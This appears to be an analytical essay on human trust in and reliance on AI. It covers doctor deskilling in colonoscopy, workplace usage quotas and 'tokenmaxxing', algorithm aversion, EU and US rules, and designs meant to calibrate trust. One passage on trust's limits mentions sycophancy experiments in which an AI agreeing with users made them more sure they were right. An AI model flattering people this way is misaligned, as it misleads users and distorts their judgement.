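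Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of examinations at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as regression to the mean would predict if those rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI alone was eroding doctors' skills.

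A drop in effort also seems more likely than "deskilling", because the doctors had 27.6 years' experience on average and it would be odd for them to lose a skill within about three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. Reduced effort is still bad for patients seen when the AI is off, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

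Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object in a letter about the study that doctors may be reallocating skill. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, as they did with calculators. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might look more carefully at hidden parts of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

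Later work has been more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and others of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. The study found that doctors did not get worse at detecting growths without AI, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the study took place at a single centre, and some of its authors had developed the AI system.

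Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but the difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

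These results are compatible with the Polish ones. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper points out that they test different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest lasting loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points.

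### Why lost skill makes reliance look better

If a person's skill declines, it becomes harder to say whether she relies on the AI too much. Accepting the AI's answer adds a(x) − h(x) to her expected accuracy, and this difference grows when h(x) falls, even if the AI has not improved.

Suppose the fracture program is right on 75 percent of a certain kind of scan, and a doctor is right on 80 percent. She should read those scans herself. Instead she leaves them to the program for a year, and her own accuracy slips to 70 percent. Now she does better by accepting the program's answers, so her reliance has become appropriate by the usual standard. But her patients get the right answer 75 percent of the time, down from 80 percent when she read the scans herself.

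A hospital that compared her work with and without the program that year would credit it with a gain of five percentage points. The Polish figures follow a similar pattern. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI arrived. Afterward, they found them in 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it, so the AI seems to help only if the earlier rate is left out. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the study doesn't establish that the AI left patients worse off. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated AI's benefits because the doctors in them did worse without it than they once would have.

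A doctor who doesn't notice that her skills have declined may also make the opposite mistake and overrule a program that is now better than she is. To judge whether she relies on the program too much or too little, she needs a recent, unbiased estimate of how accurate she is without it, and people who always work with an AI have no chance to get one. So van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to separately audit doctors' performance with and without AI.

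### When use becomes a target

Some employers have made the amount of AI use a goal in itself. Several technology companies have treated adapting to AI as roughly a matter of "simply agreeing to use the tool," an idea that AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* objects to.

A common measure of AI use at work has been the token, a fragment of text that AI companies use to bill for their models' work. It is easier to count tokens than to measure the value of what an employee does with them. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Meta employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave those at the top titles such as "Token Legend." The board recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leading user accounted for about 281 billion,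 which would have cost some $1.4 million at list prices.

That leaderboard was unofficial, and it closed two days after the press reported on it. But Meta's head of human resources had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews. In May the company laid off nearly 8,000 people. Huxiu reports that 26 employees sued, alleging that the company used token use and AI activity to help decide whom to dismiss, and that it kept counting while people were on sick or maternity leave. The allegations help explain why staff might want a high token count.

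Amazon ranked staff by their activity on an AI platform, and employees soon found they could climb the ranking by having the AI do useless tasks. This kind of behaviour became common enough to get a name, "tokenmaxxing". Press reports aren't enough to tell how common it was, but a study of another company gives a better idea.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. The rule significantly increased first-time use. But many employees sent almost exactly the required number of queries, and 31 percent of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

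The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches that had changed with those that had not. Queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline. If 31 in every 100 queries were padding before the change, about 27 of those disappeared, along with 3 genuine ones. The change in genuine queries was too small to distinguish from chance. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

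The new policy would have looked like a failure on an adoption dashboard, because the company's AI use fell by almost a third. Sales may have risen because staff regained time they had been wasting on pointless queries, but the company also changed its incentives, so the lower target may not explain the whole increase. The study is not evidence against all targets, because the company kept one and the original rule had brought in people who might otherwise never have tried the assistant.

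### What employers changed

Other companies have also moved away from measuring AI use. In September 2026, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact," as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. New guidelines dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and allowed employees to achieve the desired results with or without AI. Meta called this a clarification. A spokesperson said the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews, though some employees remember it differently.

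Amazon shut down its leaderboard because of tokenmaxxing and later revised its guideline for software engineers. The headline of Tilo's report (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, sums up the company's position. The cybersecurity company Mimecast still grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). Employees' reports of time saved would be an unreliable basis for a grade, since the programmers in METR's first trial thought they were working faster when they were working more slowly.

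These changes make it harder to earn a good review by wasting tokens, but an employer can't tell from them alone whether staff accept wrong answers. For example, a programmer whose manager judges her by finished features can still look productive while approving faulty code that nobody discovers until later.

### Required use and trust

Usage targets resemble what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, which means automating work without properly considering the people who do it. They were writing about decisions to automate a function, whereas an employee with a quota can often choose what to use the AI for. But a manager who demands 200 queries makes the same mistake by deciding how much people should use the AI without considering which tasks it does better than they do. Parasuraman and Riley also warned that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

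Employees who pad their AI usage with pointless questions ignore the answers, so they are not overrelying on the AI. The risk is with employees who try to meet the target through real work. Once they run out of tasks that the AI does well, they can reach the target only by giving it tasks they would do better themselves, where a(x) is lower than h(x). This follows from the accuracy formula, but neither Gong and colleagues nor the press reports measured it. They show that targets distort the count of AI use, but not whether targets also lead people to follow more wrong answers.

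Usage targets make it harder to infer trust from use. When people are free to choose, someone who sends 200 queries a month probably has more confidence in the assistant than someone who sends five. If the company requires 200, an enthusiast and a sceptic may send the same number. Gong and colleagues found usage clustered just at the threshold, which suggests that many employees were responding to the target and would have stopped at whatever number the company set. Davis designed his acceptance test for software that employees were free not to use. When use is required, a high usage figure mostly shows that people comply with their employer.

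In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66 percent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. Fewer than half of all respondents were willing to trust AI, so many people seem to rely on it without trusting it much, although employees who use AI aren't directly comparable with all respondents.

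These are self-reports, so people may have forgotten mistakes or blamed the AI for their own. Some will have skipped checks on trivial things, which is often sensible. KPMG also sells services that help companies adopt and govern AI, so it benefits when employers worry about careless use. Even so, an employer can't assume that employees who are told to use AI more will also check its work more.

### Two kinds of public rule

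Governments face the same choice between raising use and improving it. In April 2025 the White House budget office sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The title presents trust as one means of accelerating use, much as an acceptance model does.

Despite its title, the memorandum requires safeguards for AI with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test the system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it. Those measures could make the AI more trustworthy, which is how O'Neill recommends building trust. But an agency that judges its success by how fast adoption grows has little reason to find out whether its staff overrule the AI when they should.

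Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, treats too much trust as a hazard in itself. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The supplier must provide the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

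The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a fracture program may have to wait until 2028 for this protection.

Even when doctors are aware of automation bias, their awareness may not protect patients much. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question it, and planted errors still misled them. Article 14 also sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong answers. A hospital could warn its doctors about automation bias, give them a button to overrule the program, and still grade them on how often they use the program.

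## Underuse and the case for raising acceptance

A hospital that drops its usage targets and warns its doctors about automation bias may lead them to ignore a good program. This is also a failure of calibration, and patients get wrong answers just as they do when doctors follow bad advice. Defenders of acceptance research can argue that underreliance is more common and more harmful than overreliance. If so, a campaign to raise acceptance would usually do good.

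### Abandoning the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. Participants forecast either how successful business students had been or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. In four experiments that person was the participant, and in the other it was someone else. Before choosing, each participant saw the results of the model's earlier forecasts, the person's, both or neither.

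People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent more for the states. Yet seeing the model's forecasts made participants less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. In the largest experiment, 57 percent of participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 43 percent of those who had, according to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*.

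Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But lost confidence doesn't fully explain the aversion. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model was off by 6.5 places on average and that they were off by 8.3. The true figures were about 4.3 and 8.3. They overestimated the model's error but still rated it more accurate than themselves, yet 58 percent of them bet on their own forecasts.

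Seeing the model's forecasts made participants' trust more realistic in one respect, even though their reliance on the model got worse. Participants who had seen neither set of forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15. It actually ranked about 6 perfectly.

Businesses may also underuse algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely both to use algorithms and to forecast accurately.

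### How general the aversion is

Later researchers found that people often like algorithms. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled two decades of consumer experiments with more than 76,000 participants. On average, people responded about a fifth of a standard deviation more negatively to AI. The gap was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost vanished in the most recent years.

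Familiarity may explain part of the change. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants read about a college where either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When participants read that colleges normally used human officers, they judged the algorithm's mistake more harshly than the officer's, by 0.78 points on a six-point scale. When they read that colleges normally used algorithms, the difference fell to 0.31. If familiarity does play a part, some of the aversion may fade as AI becomes ordinary, even if no one campaigns to reduce it.

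A reluctance to give up control could also look like aversion to algorithms. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused superior agents, both human and AI.

But people who have nothing against AI can still use it too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. Each decision had two options, so whenever a person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

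The AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People lost about 14 right answers by rejecting good advice and fewer than 3 by accepting bad advice. The same figures imply that people would have been right in about 69 cases alone, were right in about 74 with advice, and would have been right in 77 if they had accepted all of it. For an employer with staff like these, encouraging them to accept more of the AI's advice in all cases looks like a good policy.

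This seems to contradict the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. One difference is that those radiologists saw a suggestion before they graded the image. In some of the studies that Berger and colleagues used, including ones on faked videos and predicting rearrest, people gave their own answer first and may have been reluctant to abandon it. Results also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. When judging book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, so accepting every suggestion would have made them less accurate.

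In other settings, underreliance can be more common than overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. In both groups, participants were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice, and they rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time.

### What people learn from using an AI

People also need to use an AI to find out when it is reliable. A doctor who has never opened the fracture program can read about its average accuracy, but she won't develop a sense of which scans it tends to get wrong. Calibration therefore depends on some initial willingness to use the system, which a new user can't get from experience. By this argument, acceptance researchers are working on the first step towards calibrated trust.

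People do learn from experience in some conditions. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Filiz and others in which people became less averse to an algorithm as they learned how its forecasts compared with the alternative. In the game with the AI called Marvin, players could learn which objects it got wrong because they gained or lost money each time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on advice from systems they had seen be accurate. But those experiments used advice in fixed formats and had not established how people adjust over repeated conversations with a chatbot, which can persuade as well as inform.

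People learn much less from using AI without feedback. The programmers in METR's first trial worked with AI on many tasks and still thought it was saving them time, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. A doctor may get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A specialist will probably notice if the program reports a fracture that isn't there, but if it misses one and the doctor sends the patient home, she may never hear about it. After a year, she could know its false alarms well but have little idea how often it misses fractures.

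Even with full feedback, rare errors are hard to learn about. If the program is wrong on 5 percent of a certain kind of scan, a doctor who sees 20 of them has a 36 percent chance of seeing no mistakes. As an AI improves, one person's experience reveals less about where it fails.

Feedback can also make people less willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true result after every practice forecast, and many then abandoned the model, although it was the better forecaster. Yet in hiring experiments by Dargnies and others, which Irlenbusch also describes, managers delegated more to an algorithm after getting feedback on their own errors. One possible explanation is that the managers had overrated themselves, so feedback lowered their opinion of their own judgement, whereas Dietvorst's participants had expected far too much of the model, so feedback disappointed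 them. If so, a company that oversells an AI to get people started may make them more likely to reject it after its first few mistakes.

To learn where an AI fails, people have to see its answers, but they don't have to follow them. A doctor can read a scan, write down her own answer, look at the program's, and later compare both with what the patient turned out to have. The learning argument therefore gives a hospital a good reason to get its doctors to open the program, but not to raise the share of answers they accept.

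### AI alone, people alone and both together

The case for raising acceptance rests on AI capability. If an AI performs better than a person on every kind of case she can tell apart, she does best by always accepting its advice. More tasks should meet this condition as AI improves, so an employer who pushes for full acceptance now may only be acting a little early.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide the broadest recent comparison. They had AI agents find and analyse experiments on people working with generative AI, and the October 2026 results cover 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

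The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people with the AI 69 percent, and people alone 55 percent.

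Underuse can also happen outside the laboratory. Irlenbusch reports a study by Awuah and others of teacher recruitment in Ghana, where full automation screened applicants better than human evaluators with AI assistance. The evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

The shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues report is based on only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons, the ones that included a test of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and leaving out the outliers reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The benchmark is also hard to meet, because the researchers know afterwards whether the person or the AI did better, while an employer has to choose beforehand. Even so, the finding seriously challenges the assumption that a human check always improves an AI's work.

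### What a higher average leaves out

An AI can beat people on average and still do worse than them on cases they could recognize, like the unusual scans at the second clinic. When the AI alone outperforms people using it in an experiment, those people combined its answers with their own badly, but they may still have had something to contribute.

Whether people have something to contribute depends on whether they have information the AI lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would always do at least as well with an AI as either would alone, and would do strictly better unless the AI's evidence already included everything she knew. A doctor who has pressed on a patient's wrist and seen him wince has evidence that a program reading only the X-ray lacks. An experiment that gives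 both the doctor and the program only the X-ray leaves that evidence out.

Real people don't weigh evidence perfectly. If the doctor and the program both suspect a fracture because of the same faint shadow, she may count that shadow as two independent signs. The model's results suggest that when the evidence overlaps heavily, a stronger AI can make someone who does this less accurate, and that full trust in the AI is not always best. Shared blind spots cause a similar problem. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), people and AI complement each other less the more often they make mistakes on the same items.

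*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that people improved on AI systems that were much stronger than they were. Teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team, picked with hindsight. The people mostly accepted the AI systems' help, since only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI answers on offer.

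*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on 122 items where the AI had low confidence and a person's help would have been most valuable. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. People who worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore keep people from contributing what they otherwise could.

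Accuracy comparisons also leave out who has to answer for a mistake. Irlenbusch cites Allen and Choudhury's finding that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the results of accepting bad advice. This can be rational when an employer holds them responsible for a system they don't control, which is a reason to change who bears the blame before trying to change how much the workers trust the AI.

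Keeping a person in charge for accountability gives patients someone to complain to, but it doesn't make the answers better if she can't tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones. An employer who cares about accuracy would then have to justify the errors her involvement adds.

### Refusals that are not mistakes

Some people refuse an AI without misjudging it. Irlenbusch cites Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024) for the idea of principled resistance, which rests on agency, dignity or a belief that some things are wrong whatever their results. He also describes an experiment by Friedrichsen and others in which listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music when they did not know its source. Once they were told, their appreciation and willingness to pay fell sharply because they cared who had made the music, not because they had misjudged how it sounded.

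One way to identify a principled refusal is to ask whether the person would still refuse if the AI were proven accurate. A nurse may refuse to enter patients' details into a chatbot because the company might keep them, and a judge may think a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can be held responsible for it. Proof of accuracy wouldn't answer either objection. Both people would count as underrelying on AI by the usual definition, but not in a way that better calibration would fix.

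Many refusals of AI rest partly on principle and partly on a prediction about how well it will perform. According to MIT, people resist AI in job interviews and medical diagnosis partly because they feel that a human can better recognize their unique circumstances. This belief about performance may be false. They also want to be seen as distinct from other people, and an accurate algorithm may not satisfy that wish.

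People's views of the alternative also matter. In a recruitment experiment by Avery and others, telling candidates that AI would assess them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. Irlenbusch suggests that such applicants may trust the algorithm because they distrust the human evaluators. Rejecting automated hiring on principle could therefore harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

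This difficulty applies to doctors as well. A patient who refuses an AI's reading of her own scan accepts the risk herself, but a doctor who refuses on principle to use the program imposes the risk on her patients. Her sincerity doesn't settle whether she should be free to refuse. But a campaign to correct her beliefs about the program's accuracy doesn't address her objection, because she objects on principle.

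### Whether trust is the right target

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026), Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol go further and question whether researchers should make calibrated trust the main goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips and injures her head. She was right to believe the tool, but she still made a poor decision.

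Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and their possible outcomes, and can at least in principle find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they may not know all the options, or even what they want. Trust calibration needs a fixed question, a correct answer to compare the AI's answer with, and a stable standard for judging it. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world problems often have none of these, so experimenters turn them into artificial small-world problems.

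They also point out that following an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. They therefore distinguish three levels at which an AI might help: choosing between options, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. A tool that only offers an answer to accept or reject helps with the first.

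The hiker example is weaker than it looks because Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers it. She relied on the tool to find the shorter path, then treated that path as the safer one. Someone with functionally specific trust would have trusted the tool about distance and looked elsewhere for advice about the storm. Large problems also contain smaller questions that have answers, such as whether a bone is broken, even if a doctor and an elderly patient then face a hard choice about surgery.

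The critique is stronger when an AI can change the standard by which people judge it. In the experiments on sycophancy, participants became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel after an AI agreed with them, and then rated that AI more highly. No one could say how often such advice is correct, so it is unclear what calibrated trust in it would be.

Benk and Sokol admit that it is hard to judge decisions by how people made them, because most of us would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also have no experiment showing that people decide better when AI helps at the higher levels. They argue that calibrated trust applies to a narrower range of problems, not that trust is irrelevant. This doesn't support maximizing acceptance, because we can learn even less from an acceptance rate about whether the hiker should have been asking for the shortest path.

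### Where the two aims agree

For problems that have right answers, the same action often both raises acceptance and calibrates trust. This happens only when the extra answers people accept come from cases where the AI is more accurate than they are.

Suppose a doctor at the second clinic ignores the program. The hospital then shows her records of how much more accurate it is than she is on routine scans, and she starts accepting its answers on those. Both someone who wanted only to raise acceptance and someone who wanted only to calibrate her trust would approve. If she couldn't tell routine scans from unusual ones, both would want her to accept all of the program's answers, because it is right more often than she is overall.

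How the hospital persuades her also matters. A friendlier screen might get her to use the program as quickly as the records did, but it would give her no reason to limit that use to routine scans. The case for persuading her depends on her refusing because she is mistaken about the program's accuracy. If she was protecting patients' privacy, the hospital would do better to change what the program does with their data.

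Raising acceptance stops improving the calibration of her trust once she accepts the program's answer on every routine scan. The next answer she accepts will be for an unusual scan, where she does better than the program, but a manager who watches only the acceptance rate would count it as more progress.

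## Designs that calibrate trust and what they cost in acceptance

A manager who tracked how often the doctor was right, rather than how often she accepted the program's answers, would want her to follow the program on routine scans and rely on her own reading for unusual ones. Designers have tried various ways to encourage this, and researchers can test a design by looking separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. If people follow the AI less often in both, the design may only have made them warier. If they reject more of the wrong answers and still accept the right ones, it has helped them tell the two apart.

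The review by Mehrotra and colleagues lists confidence scores, explanations and information about uncertainty among the ways researchers have tried to calibrate trust. Explanations can fail by making right and wrong answers equally convincing. Researchers have also measured success differently, and Wischnewski and colleagues found that the choice of measure often limited what a study could show about a design.

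### Making people think first

Some designs slow people down. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people working with an AI.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

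Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs held the same information back. In the first, participants had to click a button to see it. In the second, they made their own choice before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. For comparison, some participants did the task without AI. The table gives the averages for each group of designs, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

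| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

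Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, and none of the three designs did significantly better than the others. But when the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still found the right ingredient far less often than people with no AI.

Forcing also did little for accuracy across all the meals, raising it by only 1 percentage point. On the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 19 points, enough to add nearly 5 points to the total. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by roughly 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. People rejected more of the wrong advice but also some of the good advice, which was three times as common.

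Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the effects stayed the same regardless of error rate, forcing would raise accuracy by about 7 points with an AI that was wrong half the time and lower it by about 4 points with one that was wrong in 5 percent of cases. People would probably behave somewhat differently with a much better or worse AI, but the calculation suggests that slowing people down on every case makes less sense as the AI improves, unless its remaining errors are very harmful.

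### Why a product team would drop these designs

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support a weaker claim. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The stronger claim is based on correlations showing that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who are more trusting might follow more wrong answers whatever the design, so these correlations don't establish that people disliked a design because it made them think.

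The drop in liking is clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half of participants who scored higher on it, trust fell from 3.89 with the ordinary designs to 3.56 with the forcing designs, and the wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The other half showed no such drop. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly benefited the higher-scoring half. But when the AI was wrong, forcing improved both halves' ability to find the right ingredient by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points), so the difference in benefit is less certain than the difference in liking.

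A product team that chose by user satisfaction would probably discard the forcing designs. Preference was measured with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently," which is close to what the technology acceptance model (TAM) calls behavioural intention. A system that people find complex will also score badly on perceived ease of use. The ordinary designs score better on both measures. If the team then checked overall accuracy, it would find no difference and keep the design that people found easier.

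The team would see an advantage in forcing only if it tested people on cases where it knew the AI was wrong. It would also have to decide that following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. That may well be true in a hospital, but the makers of a recipe app could reasonably choose the design people prefer. Buçinca and colleagues expect systems with forcing to find fewer users. They suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where a model predicts it would substantially improve the decision.

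### Later tests of forcing

Newer experiments make cognitive forcing look less dependable. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing or irrelevant step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

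Participants who examined assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who imagined changes overlooked the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from participants who had no forcing questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions work best against overreliance. This is doubtful because in their own regression, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, participants given assumption questions had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than those given no questions. The safest conclusion is that the choice of question matters and a poorly chosen one may be no better than none.

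People's preferences were again a poor guide to how well a design worked. They rated both exercises together as more helpful than the assumption questions alone, though the combination didn't produce significantly better judgements and took more mental effort.

Forcing can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, possibly because people have little to check such a prediction against. A participant who pauses over a photograph of a meal can spot the potatoes, but a patient's file does not show what he will do next year.

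Research on explanations is consistent with this. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of an explanation, in the hope that they would work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, a full explanation lets people check the answer quickly, so withholding part of it adds effort and reduces the benefit.

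### A calibrated score and a calibrated user

Confidence displays show people which answers to doubt. An AI's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A doctor's trust in a program with a calibrated score can still be badly calibrated if she ignores the score or treats 80 percent as a guarantee.

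A calibrated score can also be useless. If the program at the second clinic displayed its overall accuracy of 81 percent beside every scan, the score would be calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor decide which scans to read for herself. Separate scores for routine and unusual scans would be just as well calibrated and much more helpful.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the study, 126 people judged whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60 percent for one group, 70 percent for another and 80 percent for the third.

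The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one, although the advice was equally accurate. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed that its confidence was off. The three groups also reported similar levels of trust, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem.

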